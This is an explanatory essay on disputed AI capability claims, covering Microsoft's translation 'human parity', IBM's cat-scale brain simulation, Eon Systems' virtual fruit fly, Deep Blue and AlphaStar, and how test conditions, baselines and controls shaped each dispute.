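# How contested capability milestone claims distort evaluation and public understanding of AI

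## What is a capability milestone claim, and how can people disagree about one?

A capability milestone claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached a named level of ability for the first time. Companies make such claims in papers and at product launches, prize committees make them through awards, and reporters pass them on to the public. IBM made one in 2009, when it announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. Others have claimed that a machine has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Specialists often respond that the milestone was not reached. Some of these disputes are about the facts, and others are about what the claim meant.

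A claim short enough for a headline leaves most of its content unstated. To understand such a claim, a reader needs seven pieces of information, and an announcement about machine translation illustrates all of them. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators.

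| Part of the claim | What a reader needs to know | Microsoft's claim of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which model, with what software around it | A research system that chose among candidate translations from nine models |
| Task | What the system had to do | Translate news text from Chinese into English |
| Conditions | How the test ran | Raters saw single sentences in random order, without the rest of the article |
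| Human baseline | Which people, working how | One set of translations from a commercial vendor, made from scratch |
| Threshold | What counts as success | No statistically significant difference in average score |
| Judge | Who decides | Bilingual crowd workers |
| Wording | What the public hears | "Human parity" |

The task, conditions, baseline, threshold and judge together form the success criterion, which is what a system must meet for the milestone to count. A description of the system has to include its harness, the software that gives a model its inputs, tools and memory during a test. Microsoft's harness did little more than feed in sentences and pick among the candidates. A current model may search the web or run programs through its harness, so two teams that test the same model with different harnesses can get different scores. In a 2025 call for new AI tests, the grant-maker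 Open Philanthropy therefore told applicants to document their prompts and harnesses.

The wording of a milestone claim reaches more people than any other part of it. An overclaim goes beyond the evidence, while an underclaim falls short of it. Sceptics can underclaim, by dismissing a result that did occur, as easily as promoters can overclaim.

### Three kinds of dispute

A critic who says a milestone "never happened" may be objecting to the result, to the way it meets the criterion, or to the criterion itself.

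In a dispute over the result, critics doubt that the system produced the reported output under the reported conditions. Data, logs, repeat runs and controls can settle the dispute. A control is a comparison run in which testers remove or replace the supposed cause of a result to see whether the result goes away.

Sometimes both sides accept the output but disagree about whether it meets the condition for success. For example, if the condition is that a system ties with human translators, someone has to check that it did, using suitable texts and statistics.

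Even when critics accept that a system met the criterion, they can deny that the criterion captures the ability named in the claim. This is a dispute about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In practical terms, Open Philanthropy says that high scores should go with strong real-world performance, and low scores with poor performance. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen traces many disagreements about machine intelligence to the several meanings of the word "intelligence". One expert uses it for what a system can do, another for how efficiently the system does it. Nguyen adds that the meaning of the word shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard. More test results cannot resolve such disagreements, but using separate words for the separate abilities would narrow them.

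### How Microsoft measured "human parity"

Hassan and colleagues began with an intuitive definition, under which a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equal in quality to a human's. For the test, they used a statistical version, in which parity means that people's scores for the machine's translations do not differ significantly from their scores for the human ones. They wrote that parity in this sense did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

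The team took its texts from the 2017 test set of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition, and adapted the competition's rating method. Raters saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to score, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team rescaled each rater's scores around that rater's own average to correct for harsh and lenient raters, and included deliberately spoiled translations to catch inattentive ones. It ran the evaluation three times on one sample of sentences and once on each of three others.

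With at least 1,827 ratings for each system, the machine averaged 69.0 and the vendor's human translation 68.5, a statistical tie. Microsoft's public translation service scored 56.0 and Google's 54.1. The team also rated the human translation that WMT supplied with the test set, which scored 62.1, significantly below the machine. Hassan and colleagues knew that this translation contained errors and did not base their claim on it. If they had used it as the baseline, they could have claimed that the machine translated better than people.

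A tie like this is weaker evidence than the word "parity" suggests. A study can miss a real difference if its raters are inconsistent. A direct test of equality would set in advance how small a gap must be not to matter, then check whether the true gap is smaller than that.

### What changed when others repeated the test

Microsoft published its translations and ratings, so nobody had to argue about whether the result had occurred. Two groups reran the comparison within months.

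Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, changed who rated the translations and how much text they judged at a time. They showed professional translators Microsoft's translation beside the vendor's human translation and had them choose the better one or declare a tie. For accuracy on single sentences, the human translation won 86 of 189 untied comparisons, which is not a significant difference, so Microsoft's finding of a tie held with professional raters. When the raters saw whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178 comparisons, a significant margin. The single-sentence test served as a control because it removed the context and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

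Some translation errors are noticeable only in context. In one article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", any of which could pass in isolation.

Other raters saw only the English and judged how well it read. They preferred the human version in 106 of 172 comparisons of sentences and 99 of 143 comparisons of articles. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, so the tie it found was not a measure of fluency.

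The choice of source texts also mattered. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that only about half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest were English news that WMT's translators had put into Chinese, and the machine was translating it back. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, and in this test set its vocabulary was measurably less varied. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google versions, with the neighbouring source sentences in view. On texts of Chinese origin, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's (1.94 to 1.20, on a scale derived from the rankings). On texts of English origin, Microsoft's system scored higher than the human translation (1.06 to 0.77), but the difference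 was not statistically significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings, keeping only the sentences originally written in Chinese, and the human translation scored significantly higher. This is the most damaging finding for the original claim because it relies on Microsoft's own setup, in which Microsoft's raters used a slider to rate sentences one at a time. The evidence was weaker in a model fitted to all the ratings, where the gap on Chinese-origin sentences was about 5 points out of 100 and narrowly missed significance.

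The evidence about expertise is thinner, because it comes from only five raters. The two professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine (2.25 against 1.20) than the three researchers did (1.32 against 0.94, not a significant difference), and they agreed with each other more often. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), written jointly by members of both research teams, nevertheless relied on this comparison to recommend professional translators as raters.

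The joint paper also tested a second human translation, ordered from another vendor and edited to read smoothly. One of its authors checked 150 sentences for errors without knowing which version was which. The machine's version had at least one error in 118 of them, the first human version in 81 and the second in 103. Professional raters who judged whole articles for accuracy preferred the second human version to the machine's by 50% to 41%, which is not a significant difference. They preferred the first human version to the second by 64% to 27%, so the accuracy gap was larger between the two human versions than between the second one and the machine's. On fluency, however, the second human version beat the machine's by 61% to 18%.

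Microsoft's result was real under its stated conditions, but "human parity" was an overclaim if taken to cover articles, style or original Chinese prose. The critics also overreached a little. Läubli and colleagues concluded in 2020 that machine translation had not reached the level of professional translation, but, as they acknowledged, they had tested one language direction and one kind of text with a few raters. Their own second baseline had also failed to beat the machine on accuracy. Reading the rebuttals as evidence of no progress would be an underclaim, since Toral's raters placed Microsoft's system far above Google's.

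### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

WMT adopted two of the critics' proposals in 2019. It dropped source texts that were themselves translations and let raters see the surrounding document. An English-to-Czech system that had beaten the human reference translation in 2018 lost to human translators under the new rules.

Human translations have since stopped winning so reliably under the stricter method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that used whole documents, texts originally written in the source language and, where enough text was available, passages chosen to be difficult. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other systems in 14. This is better evidence of human-level translation than Microsoft had, although Chinese to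 English was not among the pairs and the result still depends on how good the human translators were. Results were also uneven across languages, with the best system for English to Maasai averaging about 11 points out of 100.

Many standard translation tests are now close to saturation, the point at which leading systems score too high for a test to separate them. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, gives results on a widely used test of translation into and out of Chinese, with other language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 93.5 and 94.1 out of 100. When the same team had ten annotators score identical Chinese–English translations, the scores for a single translation typically had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Averaging many ratings can still reveal small differences, but a half-point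 lead means little.

In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples to find what machine translation still gets wrong. They accepted an example only if nearly all of the models on their platform failed it. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, but leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 29 models and since succeeded by Gemini 4, passed about 42% of the evaluation set. The paper makes clear that this figure does not estimate everyday quality, because the researchers chose the examples for their difficulty.

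A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how criteria can change scores. Bilingual annotators first rated translations without guidance and gave the human versions 81 points and Gemini's 77. They then read rules stating what a correct translation of each example had to get right, and rated the same translations again. The human versions rose to 91 and Gemini's fell to 68, widening the gap from 4 points to 23. Part of that shift favours the humans unfairly, since the person who wrote each rule had also written the human translation.

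### How a disputed claim could harm evaluation

The translation case suggests three possible harms, each a hypothesis that other disputed milestones can support or undermine.

- **Scores that nobody can compare.** Hassan and colleagues declined to compare raw scores even between their own rating campaigns and earlier ones. If every claim comes with its own baseline and judges, results pile up without showing how fast systems improve.
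- **Criteria fixed after the result.** Microsoft largely followed the accepted practice of its field, and the critics chose new conditions once they knew the outcome. They had good reasons, and WMT later applied some of the changes to everyone. But a critic with a free choice of conditions may always find one that a machine fails, just as a promoter may find a baseline that it beats.
- **Effort spent refuting what nobody specified.** Läubli and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis differed from Microsoft's and that a different outcome need not mean an error on either side. Their work still produced better tests, because Microsoft had published a definition and its data. Where a claimant states no threshold and releases no data, the same effort may produce only a longer argument.

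## What would count as simulating an animal's brain?

There is no agreed definition of simulating an animal's brain, whereas Microsoft's translation team defined "parity", so its critics knew what to test. A simulation can resemble a brain in size, wiring, internal activity or behaviour, and it can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. IBM based its disputed 2009 claim on a simulation that matched a cat's cortex in size, while the start-up Eon Systems based its disputed 2026 claim on the behaviour of a virtual fruit fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate.

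### IBM's cat-scale simulation

IBM's claim came with a paper, "The Cat is Out of the Bag", which Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser, Horst Simon and Dharmendra Modha presented at a supercomputing conference in November 2009. They had written software called C2 to simulate the cortex, where much of a mammal's higher processing happens, and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through SyNAPSE, a programme to design brain-inspired computer chips.

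In *Archives for 2009*, a page of posts on his own website, Modha (2009) reported that the largest simulation had about 1.6 billion neurons and 8.6 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The announcement rounded these to 1 billion and 10 trillion. The team used Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, but the simulation still ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

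A real neuron has branches that process signals along their length, but each neuron in C2 was a single point. It added up its inputs, fired when the total was high enough, and adapted its firing rate over time. The synapses imitated four kinds of channel found in cortex and could strengthen or weaken with use. The wiring followed average statistics, mostly from a study of cat cortex, because nobody had a cell-by-cell map of any cat's brain.

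The researchers fed in a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread. Modha wrote that the activity spread much as it does in recordings from real brains, and that the model sometimes swung between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. In Modha's phrase, the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". It had no body to control, and it did not learn the logo.

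### Markram's letter and the replies

Within days, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, sent an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, Bernard Meyerson. Scientific American reported that Markram called the paper a "hoax" and a "scam". His complaints about the biology, the computing and the publicity deserve separate answers.

Markram objected that the neurons were mere points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that produce a neuron's electrical signals. He also called the synapses trivial. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* quoted him as saying that "no qualified neuroscientist on the planet" would think the result close to a cat's brain, and he did not think it reached even an ant's. Modha had already granted much of this, describing the neurons as "single-compartment" and writing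 that neuroscience could not yet supply a recipe for wiring up a thinking system. The synapses were less crude than Markram suggested, but the two men hardly disagreed on the main point.

They did disagree about the computing. Markram wrote that people had been simulating large numbers of neurons as simple points for decades, that his own group had run tens of millions of them as a benchmark four years earlier, and that existing programs could immediately handle a billion. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) carried a reply from Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University. Chandler doubted that other simulators could handle so many processors or so much memory, and was impressed that IBM had kept the workload even across processors to within 0.3%. He was not an IBM ally, since his university was working for two of its competitors in SyNAPSE. Markram's benchmark was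 also far smaller than IBM's run, and a program that handles tens of millions of neurons may fail at a billion. Markram understated IBM's achievement on this point. The paper was an advance in high-performance computing, and it won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards such advances.

Markram's last complaint was that Modha had deceived the public. He saw the progression from mouse to rat to cat as a publicity stunt, and he thought IBM was misusing the term "reverse engineering". According to IEEE Spectrum, Modha corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying that he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. That is a fair defence of Modha's own wording, but a weaker defence of his partners'. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), a press release from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, announced the "first near real-time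 cortical simulation of a brain". By the fastest figure Modha gave, the software was 83 times too slow for real time. The team also put the word "cat" in the title of its paper. Anyone who concluded that IBM had simulated a cat's brain had missed the word "scale", but the press release and the paper's title encouraged that mistake.

Markram led Blue Brain, a competing project that had simulated a slice of rat brain in much finer biological detail, so he was not a neutral judge. He accused IBM of riding on Blue Brain's publicity. His own forecasts were bolder than anything in Modha's posts. In 2009 he announced that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would talk back to him and search the internet by itself. Ten years later no such machine existed, and a scientist who reviewed a paper for the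 journal eLife in 2026 referred in passing to "the failed Blue Brain mega-project". His failed forecasts do not affect his point about the neurons, which was right.

IBM's later work is the best argument against judging a simulation by its size. In 2012 the team used a larger supercomputer to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time. The synapse count was within the range of published estimates for the human brain, and the neuron count was several times too high. By size alone, this would count as simulating a human brain, but the neurons were even more abstract than those of 2009 because they represented components of a planned chip. In *1014*, Modha (2012) clarified in the announcement itself: "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." In 2009, a comparable warning appeared far down a question-and-answer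 page.

### From a wiring diagram to a virtual fly

In 2009 IEEE Spectrum remarked that nobody had managed to simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues did roughly that in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They started from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, which other researchers had traced from electron-microscope images of an adult fly's brain. Each of the 127,400 simulated neurons stood for a particular neuron in the fly, whereas IBM had used statistical averages.

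The neurons were still points, of a type called "leaky integrate-and-fire". Each has a voltage *v* that rests at *v*<sub>rest</sub>, −52 millivolts, and changes at the rate (*g* − (*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*. Here *g* is the input from other neurons, and *T*, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the charge leaks away. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. When it fires, it raises or lowers *g* in the neurons it connects to, depending on its likely chemical messenger, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Shiu and colleagues tuned a single number, the strength per synapse, and took the other constants from earlier work.

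When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the model to MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. At least for this reflex, the model's response depended on the fly's own wiring. With the real connection strengths, MN9 fired in every simulation at a standard level of sugar input. In a control where they shuffled the strengths at random, it fired in 1 simulation out of 100.

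Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes eventually to upload human minds, hired Philip Shiu and gave the model a body. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of the result and insisted, Gizmodo reported, that "what you are seeing is not an animation". In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, published on 8 March, chief executive Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy".

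### What moved the fly

Two days after that, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company explained how it had joined three existing models. Shiu's model served as the brain. A second model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, predicts activity in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The body was NeuroMechFly, which other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly and which has 87 independent joints. A physics simulator supplied gravity and contact with the ground. The parts worked together in a loop:

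1. Something happens to the body. A leg touches sugar, say, or imaginary dust settles on the antennae, and the software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model computes how activity spreads in response.
3. The software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, another group starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
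4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. Its new position changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon's brain model influenced when the simulated fly walked, turned, groomed or ate, but the body model supplied the movements. For walking, Eon slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing controllers, which are programs trained to imitate the gait of real flies. The grooming controllers were also trained by imitation. In a living fly, signals from the brain pass to a nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, where some 15,000 neurons help turn them into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. The company compared its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limit of the demonstration, which did not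 simulate how the nerve cord turns the brain's signals into movement.

The visual model contributed even less. Eon fed its output into the brain model but described the resulting activity as "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, identified the visual model as the source of the flickering neurons shown beside the fly in the video. The video therefore mostly showed activity that did not steer the fly, which viewers could mistake for the brain controlling it.

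### Where the "91%" came from

Andregg did not explain how anyone had measured "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches a 2024 result from Shiu and colleagues, who reported that 91% of their model's 164 predictions agreed with laboratory results. The model had no body then, and the predictions were about such things as which neurons respond to a taste and which ones make a fly extend its proboscis when activated, not about a virtual fly finding its way to food.

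The score also depends heavily on one experiment, without which it drops to 84%. The researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused movement in the living flies, so someone who guessed "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of those 14, which is impressive for a method with one adjustable number, though much less so than 95% sounds.

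Gizmodo attributed to Eon a claim that the virtual neurons matched the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. The figure probably came from this experiment, in which case it described whether flies moved their proboscises rather than how their neurons fired. Shiu and colleagues had warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

### What Eon conceded

In the first announcement, Andregg wrote that the company could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. Eon Systems acknowledged much more in its technical post. It had chosen by hand how strongly an output neuron should affect, for instance, turning speed. The simulation used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body, and it largely lacked hunger, hormones and learning.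 The company also wrote that nobody should yet take the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, was blunter. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quoted his complaint that he had told the company not to declare a fly uploaded without very good evidence, and that it had ignored him. Mindplex's writer agreed that "uploaded" was hype but still found the early results encouraging.

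Andregg has defended the word "uploading", telling The Verge that he does not think of it as all or nothing and that it comes in levels. He has a point, since a model can capture more or less of a brain. But if a simplified model built from a connectome is already a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one in 2024, and the milestone of March 2026 was the addition of a body. The claim "We've uploaded a fruit fly" also doesn't specify a level, and people ordinarily expect an upload to be a complete copy, as with a photograph.

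### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Andregg's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd reply. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint that eLife later published with reviews, describes a simulated fly controlled by a worm's nervous system. The group had begun the project in December 2025, and Brunton hurried to write it up once Eon's video came out.

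The researchers simulated all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They set the connection strengths from synapse counts and modeled the neurons' activity as rising and falling smoothly, because most neurons in this worm do not fire in spikes. For the body, they used a physics model of a fly with 42 actuators, which apply turning force at the leg joints, and 148 sensors, which measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles change. They fed each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons a random mixture of the sensor readings, ignoring what those neurons do in a worm.

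On the output side, they added an artificial neural network that compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and expanded these into commands for the legs. They trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward was for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. Training changed only the output network and left the worm's connections alone.

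The simulated fly's joint angles and leg coordination looked highly realistic even though its brain model used a worm's connectome. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The researchers deliberately built a model they called scientifically meaningless. A video of good walking would look much the same whether the model used a fly's connectome or a worm's. Realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is right when a trained network sits between the model and the legs.

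Behaviour can still be good evidence for the correct wiring if no other wiring could produce it. Walking is rhythmic and repetitive, and one of the eLife reviewers suspected that the worm's connectome would have more trouble with something like visual navigation. The difficulty is showing that a given behaviour depends on the correct wiring, which requires testing the wrong wiring too.

### What the reviewers found missing

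Brunton's group did not test enough incorrect wiring either. The researchers wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome equally well, because all the learning happened in the output network. In the reviews published with *The digital sphinx*, the first reviewer noted that they had not tested this and asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Without such controls, the experiment shows that a worm's connectome is compatible with fly-like walking, but not that the connectome contributed nothing.

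Worms crawl by bending in waves, and two of the three reviewers suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied rhythms that the output network turned into steps. Researchers think that simple rhythm-generating circuits drive walking in real flies as well. If so, the sphinx is still a bad emulation of a fly, but "meaningless" is too strong. The reviewer who doubted that the trick would work for navigation also asked whether the researchers could have discovered from the results that their model was nonsense, had they not known it from the start.

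The first reviewer had some sympathy for Brunton's group. Eon had announced its fly without a paper, code or much description of its methods, so the group had to refute "an undefined target" and choose its own task, model and training method. The reviewer added that the warning about trained models applies equally to academic work that does disclose its methods, and that much of the field neglects controls.

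It is unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to connect its parts. Eon says engineers set the links between brain and body by hand and attached them to controllers trained by imitation. The two descriptions may overlap, since Brunton's group used reinforcement learning to imitate real flies. The designs still differ, because the sphinx's output network had to turn the worm's activity into a force at every joint, while Eon's controllers could already produce walking and needed only a speed and direction as input. The sphinx therefore cannot prove that Eon's connectome contributed nothing. But both systems have a trained component that can produce convincing movement whatever the quality of the brain model behind it.

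Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could check by shuffling the connectome, as Shiu had done in 2024, and running its demonstration again. Turaga is probably right about walking, because the gait comes from the controllers. Feeding might be different, because Eon uses MN9 to start it and shuffling nearly always silenced MN9 in the earlier test. A fly with scrambled wiring might therefore walk onto the sugar but fail to eat it. That result would show that the connectome contributes to a specific behaviour, which would be more informative than the original video.

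### Criteria for a real emulation

A brain emulation, unlike a looser simulation, is meant to reproduce a particular brain's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In Carboncopies Foundation's comparison, a program that has to escape from a maze succeeds if it gets out by any method, but an emulation of an animal in the maze succeeds only if its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the animal's. A ready-made body can hide a failure to reproduce this activity by turning bad signals into good steps. An easy environment can also hide it, if there is only ever one sensible thing to do next.

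The foundation proposes three questions but accepts that the field has not agreed on a full list. The first is whether the model's internal activity matches the animal's. Flies have a kind of compass, a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the animal is facing, and researchers could look for it in a model. This is achievable, since Shiu and colleagues cite an earlier model with similarly simple neurons that reproduced the compass accurately. The foundation also wants a match when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Shiu's model cannot provide one, because its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. IBM's team compared its simulation with brain recordings in 2009, but the announcement described a "remarkably similar" pattern without setting a threshold for similarity.

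The second question is whether the model's internal state changes as the animal's does. A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Eon's simulated fly has no hunger, which the company listed among the model's limitations.

The third question is whether the model includes one individual's memories or particular connection strengths. Shiu's model takes its connections from a scanned brain, but synapse counts may not capture what that fly had learned. A direct test would be to teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and see whether its emulation avoids the smell while an emulation of an untrained fly does not.

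These questions do not all apply to every project. Studying how flies taste sugar doesn't require one fly's memories, and the foundation says that an emulation's purpose determines what it must reproduce. Individual memory does matter for an "upload", the word Andregg chose. Even the first question can't be answered without a numerical threshold, because no two living flies have identical brain activity. A reasonable threshold might require the model to differ from its original by less than two flies of the same kind differ from each other. The right level of detail is also unsettled. In 2009 the neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that nobody knew whether the basic unit to model was the neuron, the synapse or the ion channel, and the eLife reviewers were still raising much the same problem in 2026. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for grading the fidelity of emulations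 and uploads, and plans to ask other researchers for comments.

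## When has a machine beaten humans at a game?

The rules of a game determine who won, whereas researchers have no agreed test for a simulated brain. But a win shows only that one machine beat certain people on a certain day, and the word "superhuman" also covers games the machine has not played and opponents it has not faced. In the best-known cases, almost everyone accepts the score, but people argue about who the humans were, what the machine could see and do, and whether anyone had a chance to look for its weaknesses.

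### Deep Blue and Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played two six-game matches against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov won the first, in February 1996, by 4–2. IBM then doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions a second, and Deep Blue won the second match, in May 1997, by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament speed, as the Computer History Museum words the milestone in *Garry Kasparov, C.J. Tan, and Monroe Newborn* (1997).

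Kasparov did not dispute the score, but he suspected that the machine had received help. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet bishop move that he thought too subtle for a computer. He resigned that game, though according to analysis soon afterwards he could have drawn it. He hinted that a person had intervened, and he asked to see the computer's logs. IBM denied any human help during play. As Fine reported for MSNBC in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, the company agreed to seal each day's printouts but did not promise that Kasparov would ever see them. It later published the logs online. Sealing the logs preserved the evidence but did not help settle the accusation while the public was paying attention.

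The rules let IBM's programmers and chess advisers adjust the program between games, so *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes his opponent as a machine together with humans. Kasparov had asked for other games that Deep Blue had played, so that he could prepare as he would for a human rival. IBM refused, and he practised against ordinary PC programs. Fine reported that Kasparov's terms for a third match were that other players could study the machine's earlier games and that nobody would adjust it during the match.

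IBM refused Kasparov a rematch. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997), a chess column in The Spectator, quoted a company spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." No rematch took place later either, and accounts differ on who declined. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000), another chess column, described an open letter in which Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's three main programmers, wrote that Kasparov had effectively backed out. In other accounts, Hsu declined.

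Deep Blue met the stated criterion of winning a match in 1997, but six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger, so a rematch would have been useful. Only three of the games had a winner, and Deep Blue won two of them. If two equal players play three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two. Over the 1996 and 1997 matches combined, Kasparov scored 6½ to 5½, although the 1996 machine was slower.

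That evidence came from later machines. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a computer with an ordinary dual-core processor, beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2, and modern programs are far stronger than Deep Blue. Kasparov said in 2016 that he had gained respect for the Deep Blue team and now thought less of both his own play and the machine's. The claim that computers had overtaken people at chess went beyond the evidence in May 1997 but was soon justified.

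### AlphaStar's speed and eyesight

StarCraft II is a war game in which both sides gather resources, build armies and fight at the same time, on a map they can see only in part. Quick hands therefore matter more than in chess at slow time controls, where players take turns. On 24 January 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), called the program the first AI to defeat a top professional and said the matches were played "without any game restrictions".

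AlphaStar played StarCraft II unmodified, but under narrow conditions. It had learned only one of the game's three playable races, Protoss, and only against Protoss opponents on a single map. TLO normally plays a different race. DeepMind also picked a new agent from its trained pool for each game, so the professionals had less chance to exploit a weakness they had spotted.

Most of the argument was about speed, which players measure in actions per minute. DeepMind reported averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made AlphaStar the slowest of the three. Five days later the company clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his count and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who found bursts of more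 than 1,000 actions per minute lasting five seconds. Each of those bursts would contain at least 83 actions, compared with 23 at AlphaStar's average pace. A burst in the middle of a battle can decide a game while barely changing the average.

Even the right peak figure would not settle the comparison. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* lists factors that a raw count of actions misses, including click accuracy and whether the actions happen in combat. Human players also use some of their actions to move the camera, which shows only part of the map at a time. AlphaStar did not need a camera because it read the attributes of every visible unit directly, as if the view were zoomed all the way out.

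DeepMind ran a partial control by training a version that had to move a camera as people do. On the company's internal ratings, this version was almost as strong as the original. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through its click rate or its view of the map. The evidence was too weak to support this, because the internal ratings came from games between programs, and the control removed the wide view but left the bursts of fast clicking. The camera version lost its only game against a professional, MaNa, but DeepMind had trained that prototype for just seven days, so this one loss doesn't prove that the camera mattered either.

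According to Scientific American, critics had said that the program's superhuman speed and precision made the first matches unfair, and DeepMind restricted its reflexes before releasing it onto the game's European servers in July 2019. Nature published the results that October.

| | Matches of December 2018 | Public games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Protoss only | All three |
| View | All visible units at once | A movable camera |
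| Speed | Bursts above the professionals' | At most 22 separate actions in five seconds |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players online |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

The second result is better evidence of skill, and the researchers claimed less for it. A program rated above 99.8% of ranked players has not necessarily beaten the best of them. In Nature, the researchers also now agreed with their critics that StarCraft was designed around human limits and that a player without those limits is playing a different game.

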